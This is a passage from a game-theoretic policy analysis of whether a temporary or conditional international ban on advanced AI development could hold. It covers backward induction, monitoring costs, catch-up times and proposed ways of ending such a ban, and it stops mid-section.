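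The illustration also assumes that a two-month lead is worth twice as much as a one-month lead, but even a small lead might decide everything. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out of the race. This depends on whether a firm that is behind could still leapfrog the leader. If any lead were worth 10, starting one month early would gain 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, even if the rival noticed after a month. Inspectors would then have to catch a breach almost immediately.

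Gan's model has mixed implications for leapfrogging in AI, because a lead of a few months can be decisive, but knowledge also spreads from the leader to the follower.

### What happens after the last month

The argument so far leaves out that the parties would go on dealing with each other after the ban ends in month 24. They could then reward or punish each other for what they did during the ban.

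This can stop the unraveling in the last round, where it starts. According to *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985), under weak conditions players can sustain, on average, almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, if the game is long enough. One condition is that each player has more than one equilibrium payoff in the single-round game. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, but the stag hunt meets it because hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are both equilibria. In the last round, the parties can therefore reward good behavior by hunting the stag or punish bad behavior by hunting hares, and neither would want to depart from either arrangement alone.

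*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) generalizes this by adding an "end-game" to a repeated game. The end-game needs a good outcome and a bad outcome for each player, both stable, with a large enough difference between them. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting in round 10 gains 2 points, so a loss of slightly more than 2 in the end-game is enough to deter it. The same penalty deters defection in earlier rounds, even in a game of a thousand rounds, because a player who defects sooner also loses the cooperation that would have followed.

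In the 24-month illustration with a six-month detection time, a party gains 6 by starting early. The ban would hold if a party that broke it lost something worth more than 6 after month 24, in addition to the 6 it already loses. A place in a jointly managed restart might be worth that much.

Benoît and Krishna also describe a financial version. Two parties in a prisoner's dilemma each put money into a joint account, which grows to 8 by the end. They take 4 each if both have cooperated, but if one has defected, the other takes all 8. The defector accepts this because the account pays out only if both name the same division, so it would get nothing by refusing either. In their example, defecting in the last round gains a party 3 but loses it its 4 from the account, so both cooperate. They suggest that the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may serve a similar purpose.

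A penalty at the end of a ban deters cheating only if the other parties could still hurt a government that had secretly gained a lead in AI. A gold watch matters to an employee who has nothing better to gain by misbehaving. But a government that came out of a ban with a decisive lead might not care about losing a deposit or its place in a joint project, and could ignore the others' threats.

The faster the parties can react, the smaller the penalty they need. Benoît and Krishna consider a game of fixed length in which the players can change their moves more and more often. As they react faster, each breach gains less before the others respond, and the necessary end-game penalty shrinks toward zero. In the 24-month illustration, the penalty for breaking the ban has to be at least twice the detection time in months, which is 12 if the rival takes six months to notice, 2 if it takes one month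 and 0.5 if it takes a week. It cannot be zero, because even a day's undetected lead would then be worth taking.

### "Why I Think Pause is Impossible"

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, where many people discuss the risks of AI, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a ban having an end date. It claims that an AI race has a built-in end, because the first party to reach a certain level of capability would pull ahead so fast that the others would give up.

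The author argues that cooperation in repeated games depends on the game having some chance of going on forever, and that this chance is zero if the yearly chance of somebody reaching the decisive level does not shrink. The theory requires less than this. Patient players can cooperate in a game that has a 99% chance of continuing each year, even though it is certain to end eventually. The author partly concedes this in a footnote and relies instead on the point that a party chooses to end the AI race and wins a prize by doing so. That is a serious point, because it removes the later rounds in which the others could have punished the winner.

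The post's second argument is that a research program can look exactly like narrow AI or safety work until it crosses the decisive level. Retaliation comes too late if the leader can make its advantage permanent before others notice. In the 24-month illustration, this amounts to claiming that *d* is always too large. The argument is more persuasive for algorithms than for chips, which inspectors can count.

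The author then compares regrets, meaning the gap between what a party gets and the best it could have got. A party that pauses might lose everything to a secret defector, while one that defects might get caught and face a limited penalty. Since nobody can determine the probabilities, the author recommends defecting, the action with the smaller worst-case regret.

The recommendation depends on what counts as the worst case. Suppose dominance is worth 100, the status quo 10, defeat 0 and punishment −20. Pausing then risks a regret of 100 and defecting a regret of 30. Now suppose the winner might also lose control of its own superintelligence, an outcome worth −100. Defecting then risks a regret of 110, and pausing becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented, but people propose a ban to prevent outcomes like this.

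One commenter raised this objection, and Scher and colleagues make a similar one when they call the incentive to defect illusory. The commenter added that the danger should fall as people learn more, and that a ban gives them time to learn. For detection, the commenter suggested the painful but simple solution of nobody building very advanced chip factories or giant data centers.

The author replied that the possibility of disaster makes the prize a gamble but doesn't solve the detection problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is using its chips for alignment research or for cheating. The author agreed that factories are easier to check than software, but noted that the decisive threshold is a level of capability, which better methods could also reach. The author also doubted that a pause would settle how dangerous AI is, since each side could read the same results as evidence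 for its own view. The most reckless parties would also be the most willing to cheat, so a pause might put them in the lead.

The commenter also observed that as researchers come closer to building powerful AI safely, the fear that keeps everyone from racing goes away. The parties are then back in an ordinary contest for advantage, with the ban about to end. Coordinating the last stretch of a ban would therefore remain a problem even if the parties had solved all the others. In the 24-month illustration, success in safety research would raise the value of a month's lead just as month 24 approached.

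The author tentatively proposes that countries entangle their AI development, for instance by letting Chinese firms work freely with American ones, so that everyone reaches the decisive level together. Another commenter wanted to spread AI training among people across borders and social classes, and argued that openly shared capabilities work makes the race less winner-take-all. Both proposals aim to make a lead worth less. In the illustration, if a month's lead were worth 1 instead of 3, nobody would start early, however long it took to notice. But openly shared work would also speed up AI development, which a ban is supposed to stop, and the author admits that their own proposal "may be a really bad idea".

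## Models of AI pauses between rival states

The 24-month illustration gave each government a fixed number of months before its rival noticed a violation. In a real pause that margin would probably shrink, because factories would keep making chips while nobody trained new AI models on them. Gan models this shrinkage to estimate how long two rivals would find a pause worth keeping. The model is tested on the five-year pause in Plan A, although the worked example lasts 36 months.

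### How a lead wears away while nobody trains

In the example, a follower is six months behind a leader when both stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly starts again, it catches up partly through its own research and partly by picking up knowledge from the leader. This knowledge closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

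If the follower's own research stayed at its initial speed, the catch-up time would be

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own at the start. With *δ* = 0.106 and *u* = 4.4, this comes to about 16 months. Gan's figure is 12 because the follower gains more chips and better models on the way.

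If the follower complies for two years and then cheats, the gap and the flow of knowledge from the leader are the same as on the first day. But the follower's research capacity has quadrupled, so *u* is only 1.1 and the formula gives about 7 months. Gan's full calculation gives 5.74 months. The leader would have less than half the time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' best models would not have changed.

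*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, proposes modeling an AI pause on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The difficulty is that such a margin can shrink even when everyone complies. In Gan's example, a one-year margin falls to 8.6 months after a year of full compliance. To keep it at a year, the parties would have to stop the follower's research capacity from growing, for instance by limiting its chips. The hardwired pause would do something close to this.

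### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan then models a single review date as a game in which each country chooses to pause or advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

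Monitoring makes a breakout risky. If inspectors find the secret program in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. Complying guarantees 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of finding the program in time (0.7 / 2.2). With a 12-month response window, inspectors reach that threshold if they take about 31 months on average to find a running program. A shorter window requires faster detection.

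Faster inspectors cost more, and neither country will pay more for them than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. This limits how much monitoring both countries will pay for, while deterring cheating requires a minimum level. In the example, the minimum equals the maximum when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

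| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, just over halfway through the 36-month pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay them enough to do it.

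A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating only because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. If a country cheated anyway, its breakout would succeed 68% of the time. To bring that down to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The agreement can therefore deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but it offers little protection against one that miscalculates or is willing to gamble.

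Even with enough monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium. The two countries are then in something like a stag hunt, so they still have to trust each other to pause.

### What moves the limit

The date of month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose, and no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Gan calls the date a conditional boundary, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The table shows how far the date moves when one input changes.

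| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
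| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring matters most. Governments don't yet know how much inspecting data centers would cost or how well it would work, so reasonable estimates could easily differ by a factor of two in either direction.

Near-equal rivals catch up sooner because they depend less on borrowed knowledge. A follower that is still six months behind but has the leader's computing power relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

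If the two states are also equal in capability, a secret program puts the cheating state ahead on the first day. The outcome then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the pause is worth keeping until month 12.4.

The main example assumes a weak follower, whose own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. A Chinese program would probably do better than that, so a pause between the United States and China seems likely to end before month 18.9 unless monitoring turns out to be cheap.

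Under matched safety research, both countries commit to the same safety program, and inspectors check it along with the pause. This leaves the catch-up time unchanged but makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then slightly less tempted to cheat and willing to pay slightly more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The gain disappears if checking the safety program raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

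### The last months of the pause

Gan's game doesn't cover the last period, where unraveling would start. From month 31.8 onwards, the follower needs more time to catch up than the pause has left. The leader will restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, so the payoff of 3.2 no longer makes sense. Gan says the game doesn't apply from that point, so it can't show whether the last four months unravel.

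Whether they would depends on what a head start is worth. In the 24-month illustration every month of lead has value, so states have the most reason to start a secret program in the last months. In Gan's game a secret program benefits the follower only if it overtakes the leader, so the follower has the least reason to start one then. But a follower that started in month 33 would still narrow the gap before competition resumed, and a government might think that well worth doing.

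The leader could also cheat. Gan sets the time available to catch the leader at 12 months throughout, but new chips would speed up the leader's secret program too. By Gan's formula, in month 33 that program would need only about 2.4 months to make the progress that takes 12 months at the start. If that much progress is decisive, the leader could still gain from breaking out three months before the end.

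An early end date can help a pause hold until it is due to end in this model. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. If the pause were due to end before about month 25.8, a follower that started at month 18.9 would not have time to catch up. So a two-year pause would never reach the stage at which it isn't worth keeping. If the leader could also break out with 12 months' worth of progress, the longest such pause would be about 19 months. Gan mentions an earlier scheduled restart as one way to keep an agreement within its limits.

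A shorter pause is less safe. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 7% after a two-year joint pause and 2.3% after three years. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's program. If the other country continues anyway, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

Gan solves the model separately for each review date and leaves out how the countries would renew or renegotiate the agreement. If both governments know that the pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, that month is in effect a known last period, whatever date the treaty names, and backward induction could start from there. Gan expects repeated renewal to make agreement easier, because each side would have more future cooperation to lose. That seems right while the next renewal looks likely, but repeated renewal would not help at a renewal that both sides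 expect to fail.

One result suggests that a follower has less reason to cheat than the game implies. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then has nobody to learn from. The leader still reaches AI that outdoes human experts in every field first, in month 39.6, because new chips let it do in 3.6 months what would have taken 18 at the start. Breaking out is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a military advantage. A stronger follower might not lose its lead so easily.

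### When the risk of catastrophe removes the temptation

The danger is also much lower in Gan's payoffs than in the simulation. Under the simulated risks, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout, because joining a race would probably be fatal. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause is worth keeping only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed program carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the pause fails almost immediately.

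The danger of building superintelligence can also remove a state's wish to break out of a pause, as in Carlsmith's example. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, uses simple payoffs to work out how great the danger must be. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If a side builds it and keeps control, that side gets a prize and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. The table sets victory at 1, defeat at −1 and catastrophe at −9, and gives one government's payoffs for two estimates of the risk that a builder loses control.

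| | Risk of 20% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government builds | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival builds | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Both build | −1.8 | −0.45 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is 5% and a stag hunt when it is 20%, with the change at 10%. In general, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *D*), where *D* is how many times worse catastrophe is than victory is good. The threshold is 1% if *D* is 99 and 50% if *D* is 1.

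The post responds to two arguments that a halt is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a halt agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%. His claim holds only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. A commenter objected that a leader might see victory as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would raise both the value of winning and the risk needed for deterrence. The author doubts that government leaders think this way yet.

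The unraveling argument can apply to a temporary ban even when a permanent pause would be a stag hunt. The post's payoffs describe a permanent pause, in which neither government gains by defecting as long as the other keeps the ban, if both put the risk that a race ends in catastrophe at 20%. On the last day of a temporary ban, the value of waiting depends on what happens next. If both governments will race as soon as the ban ends, waiting is worth −1.8, while starting first is worth −1.0 if a head start is enough to win. Each government is then tempted to defect on the last day, despite the risk.

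If the risk is still 20% when the ban lapses, both states would rather keep pausing even without a ban, so they need not race. The end date does harm only if each state takes it as a sign that the other is about to start racing. A treaty that sets a date for resuming competition makes that easy to believe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out more fully when a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. Each of two states chooses to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which removes that risk. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth between 0 and 1 depending on how much the winner dominates, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't stop it, so one state eventually wins even if both pause.

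If the two states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing, each expects a payoff of 0.5 when both pause. By the paper's formulas, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. Below that, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

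These thresholds depend on other conditions. If the loser keeps 0.3 of the prize, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8 and the upper one to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning.

When one state is ahead, the two have different incentives to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would then pause whatever its rival did once *C* passed about 1.4, but the laggard would race against a pausing leader until *C* reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In a ban between unequal states, the laggard is therefore more likely to break it.

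The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would bring a moratorium closer. It cites expert statements, polls and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence about what governments will do, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and the polls measure public worry, while the model depends on what leaders believe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

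The states also choose only once, so the model cannot represent the last month of a ban. The authors expect that in a version that unfolds over time, pausing would make sense until further safety work added less than a state could gain by moving first. A ban would then have a natural end, and each state would try to resume development slightly before the other.

### Models in which general AI may arrive at any time

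In other recent models, too, the danger of a race can make cooperation depend on trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race risks a great-power war as well as loss of control. Rational states should then prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other.

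Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, put this into a formula in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between normal development and a faster, riskier kind, and neither can stop. Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and a country that develops normally has a 20% chance of being first against a faster rival. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance from 50% to 80%, which is worth 3 (30% of 10). If the shared harm from the extra danger is less than 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, the countries face a coordination problem.

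In a second version, general AI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, so no round is known to be the last. Until it arrives, countries earn something from ordinary progress. In the example, suppose the shared danger lowers payoffs by 2, so that speeding up gains 1 if general AI arrives that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, countries keep to normal development as long as it earns them at least 0.11 more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50%, it must earn them at least 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as general AI comes closer, although the model keeps the chance the same in every round.

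*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its basic model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, the option of a preemptive strike or repeated play makes matters worse, even though repetition usually helps players cooperate. In the model, only the accumulating risk of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

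### When the two sides judge the risk differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. But states seem likely to disagree about the risk, and the payoffs in the LessWrong post illustrate the effects this could have.

One government whose risk estimate is below the threshold is enough to start a race. Suppose government A thinks a race has a 20% chance of killing everyone and government B thinks the chance is 5%. B does better by building, whatever A does. A would like a joint pause, but if it knows B's estimate, it expects B to build. A then gets −1.8 by building too and −2.6 by holding back, so both build.

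If A doesn't know what B thinks, it has to guess whether B will pause. If A puts the risk at 20%, pausing is its better choice when it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause too. If A puts the risk at 12%, just above the threshold for a stag hunt, it needs to be 81% sure that B will pause. A ban between governments that are only mildly worried would still be a stag hunt, but a small doubt about the other side could end it.

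Monitoring can make up for some of the disagreement. By Gan's reasoning, A could hold B to the ban if inspectors had at least a 53% chance of finding a secret program in time, because B would gain 0.5 if the program went undetected but end up in a race worth −0.45 if it were found. A must also be willing to restart its own program, and at these payoffs it is. Better evidence about the danger might also help, if B would believe it.

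The disagreement could also arise during the ban. Suppose A initially puts the risk at 20% and B at 12%, so both want to pause. Safety research goes well, and after some years A's estimate has fallen to 12% and B's to 5%. B is now in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain by starting early, while A still wants the ban to continue. A would have to allow for this from the beginning.

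## Uncertain end dates and bans tied to a condition

Backward induction has to start from a known last period, and a ban doesn't need to have one. Suppose the parties meet every year to decide whether to continue, so nobody knows beforehand which year will be the last. A party that starts developing general AI early then risks losing years of mutual restraint, and if it expects enough of them, it does better to wait.

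### How likely the ban must be to survive

In this example, two parties play the same prisoner's dilemma once a year, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *s* is the chance that the ban survives each review. Each party keeps the ban until the other breaks it, then defects for good, a strategy game theorists call permanent retaliation.

If both keep the ban, A gets 3 this year, 3 next year with probability *s*, 3 the year after with probability *s*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *s*). If A defects, it gets 5 this year and 1 in each later year, which adds up to 5 + *s* / (1 − *s*). Keeping the ban is at least as good for A if

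*s* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on restoring cooperation in games with a known end, gives the same boundary for prisoner's dilemmas in general. Below that boundary, the parties cannot sustain cooperation even if the game never ends.

The threshold can also be stated more simply. If A defects, it gains 2 points now but loses 2 points for every later year that restraint would have lasted, so the ban can hold if the parties expect at least one more year of restraint. This condition still applies when the chance of survival changes from one review to the next.

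The 50% figure depends on B noticing a breach within a year. If B takes two years, A collects 5 points twice, and *s* has to be at least 0.71. However long B takes, the ban needs at least an even chance of lasting until B notices. A higher payoff from undetected work also raises the threshold. If a year of it were worth 21 points instead of 5, *s* would have to be at least 0.9, and a ban with a 10% chance of ending each year would barely hold.

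Even above the threshold, restraint is not guaranteed, because both parties defecting from the first year is still an equilibrium. The ban holds only if each party expects the other to keep it.

### "At most ten years"

Governments might accept an uncertain end date more readily if the treaty also set a maximum length. Suppose a ban has a 90% chance of surviving each yearly review but lapses after ten years at the latest. On the first day, the parties can expect it to last about six and a half years, far above the threshold.

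The ten-year maximum still gives the ban a last year. The ban has only a 39% chance of reaching its tenth year, but nothing can follow that year, so backward induction runs from there to the first. *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) models games of this kind, finite but of unknown length, and finds that cooperation is not an equilibrium in them. A ban with a constant 90% chance of surviving each year and no maximum has no last year, although it will almost certainly end at some point.

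The induction fails if the maximum isn't common knowledge. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) creates this situation by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other a number that is five too low. Neither knows who has the true number. A player who is told 20 therefore can't tell whether the game ends after 20 rounds or 25. If it ends after 25, the other player was told 25 and thinks it might end after 30. No maximum is common knowledge, and cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium, though so is defecting throughout.

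A maximum length written into a treaty is about the clearest example of common knowledge. Two governments that each privately guessed the other would lose patience after roughly ten years would be better able to sustain a ban than two that had signed a ten-year limit.

Some theorists would reject the induction itself. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) assumes that each player follows a plan of permanent retaliation with the same probability at every point in the game, so a player can't comply for nine years and cheat only in the tenth. Under this assumption, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation is an equilibrium in any game of three rounds or more. The assumption may fit a government whose agencies comply out of routine, but it rules out a leader who could order a secret program in the ninth year.

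### Until alignment is solved

A ban that lasts until researchers have solved alignment has no maximum length, because nobody can know in advance when they will succeed. Such a ban avoids the main fault of a fixed end date, which is that the danger may outlast it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which a developer would have to pause for 35.5 months to learn enough to continue within its risk limit, but its lead over its rivals allows a pause of only 12 months.

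But the parties can often see a solution coming, because researchers publish results, other researchers test them, and officials hear about both. As the solution gets closer, everyone knows that the next review is more likely to lift the ban.

Benoît and Krishna give an example in which a foreseeable change of this kind can rule out cooperation from the start. Each player gets 2 if both show restraint and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other loses 3. The chance that the game continues starts near 100% and falls gradually towards 50%. There is no last round, but cooperation at these payoffs requires at least a 60% chance of continuing. The players know that the chance will eventually drop below 60% and stay there, so cooperation must fail at that point. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round, however slowly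 the chance falls. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the threshold is 50%, the chance never falls below it, and cooperation can last.

The same reasoning applies to a conditional ban. Suppose the chance of lifting it at each review is 10% while alignment looks unsolved and 60% once a solution looks close. The ban's chance of surviving each review then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. These chances are invented, and the argument is deduced from the formula, not based on observations of real bans. The table shows the results for different expectations.

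| Chance of surviving the next review | Chance of surviving each later review | Further years of ban to expect | Can the ban hold now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | Yes |

In the third row, the parties defect now, even though they expect 1.5 more years, which seems to be enough. They know that restraint will fail after the next review, when they will expect only 0.67 more years, so the later years are worth nothing to them. A foreseeable and lasting jump in the chance of lifting the ban therefore works like an end date.

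The last row shows an exception, where a single dangerous review doesn't undo the ban because the danger ends when the review does. This could happen if the review tested one proposed solution and a failure meant researchers had to start over. The parties would then keep the ban through the review because it might last for years afterward.

Whether the jump is predictable also matters. Suppose that, each year the ban survives, there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough that makes lifting likely. The chance of another year with the ban in force and no breakthrough is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the parties can keep the ban until the breakthrough comes, though probably not afterwards. But if the condition is a five-year record of success, the ban could in theory unravel from the first day. A condition that researchers might meet suddenly is therefore safer, in this respect, than one they meet on a visible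 schedule.

The payoffs from the 24-month illustration lead to a similar result. Suppose a rival takes six months to notice a breach, and a ban renewed at the next review would last another 12 months on average. A government that starts six months before the review gains 6 if the ban ends there and loses 6 if it continues, so starting early is worthwhile when the ban is more than 50% likely to end at the review.

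### What a solution would do to the temptation

Solving alignment would change the payoffs as well as the chance that the ban is lifted. The table shows the payoffs of Gan's game recalculated with the risks of catastrophe halved and then removed. Unlike in Gan's analysis, these are payoffs for each period of a repeated game.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both pause | Advancing alone | Both race | Survival chance needed | Loss if a race replaces restraint |
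|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's game | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| Half as high | 2.65 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| None | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

As the danger falls, a ban needs a better chance of survival to hold, but reviewers become more likely to lift it. A collapse would also do less harm, because each country would lose 0.6 in a race instead of 1.5. If alignment really were solved, an early end would mostly waste some effort and give someone an advantage. The greater danger is that governments mistake a partial solution for a complete one, which would weaken the ban while a race could still be catastrophic.

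A government whose researchers find a safety method that seems to work could keep it secret. Its rival would still believe that the ban had many years to run, but the government itself would have more to gain from a breakout, so uncertainty about the end date would not restrain it. The matched safety research that Gan proposes would help, since inspectors and scientists from both countries would follow the same program. But it would also make every breakthrough common knowledge, so both sides could more easily see the end of the ban approaching. A secret breakthrough is probably worse, because only one side can react to it.

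Governments would also try to influence the finding on whether the condition had been met, and a country that was behind would want more proof. This delay would make the ban more likely to survive each review, which helps it hold. But if the leading country concluded that no evidence would satisfy its rival, it would stop using the condition to decide when to leave.

### How Finke grades the possible endings

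Finke looked for precedents for ending a ban when a condition is met and found little that helped. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed sets criteria for the whole treaty to end once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly specify how a single state may leave.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a cap on training computation, and that they cannot shut down each other's projects by technical means. Governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke grades possible endings by four criteria: how accurately an ending tracks the danger, how easily the parties can verify that its condition is met, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether it has worked before. The grades are Finke's own judgments.

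| Way of ending or relaxing the ban | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI accidents or misuse | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
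| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness means safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only option that Finke grades high on accuracy. Finke thinks signatories should give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. If they feared it less, they would care more about sovereignty.

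Finke raises the problem of early preparation only for a fixed end date, which would also tell interested groups exactly when to press governments about renewal. But preparedness research that is visibly close to success could prompt the same behavior. If so, ending a ban when that research succeeds, the most accurate condition, would share a weakness with ending it on a fixed date, the least accurate.

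### Who judges the condition

The parties could appoint a council of experts and lift the ban when it approves. Finke suggests two kinds of question for the council. The first is how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over, say, the next 25 years, both with and without the agreement. Governments would often disagree with the answer, because they might worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or accept more risk than the council does. The second kind is narrower, such as whether researchers have solved a list of problems chosen in advance. Governments would find these questions easier to accept, but solving the problems might not make AI safe.

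One of Finke's examples shows how a precise test can mislead. Well-paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, the ban's condition would have counted as met.

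The experts might also disagree with each other. Finke expects that a survey of AI researchers in the United States and China would currently produce contradictory answers with no clear majority, but thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent. A council as divided as that would keep the ban in place for a long time. But if its members changed their minds publicly, one by one, governments could count how many more votes were needed to lift the ban. Secret deliberations would hide the count from the public, but probably not from the governments that appointed the members.

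Finke therefore recommends leaving the decision with the parties. The ban would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the ban by two years or end it. Once they agreed, they would raise the cap in steps as developers met the conditions.

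This is a sensible approach while nobody can yet write a good condition. But the parties would know that the ban might end in the fifth year, and they would begin to see well beforehand whether they were going to agree. If they could use the extension only once, a ban without agreed conditions would last at most seven years, and the induction could start from there.

### What happens if the parties disagree

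If governments deadlock at a review, a ban that renews by default continues, while one that expires by default ends. The table shows the chance that a ban between two governments survives a review under each rule, assuming each government decides independently.

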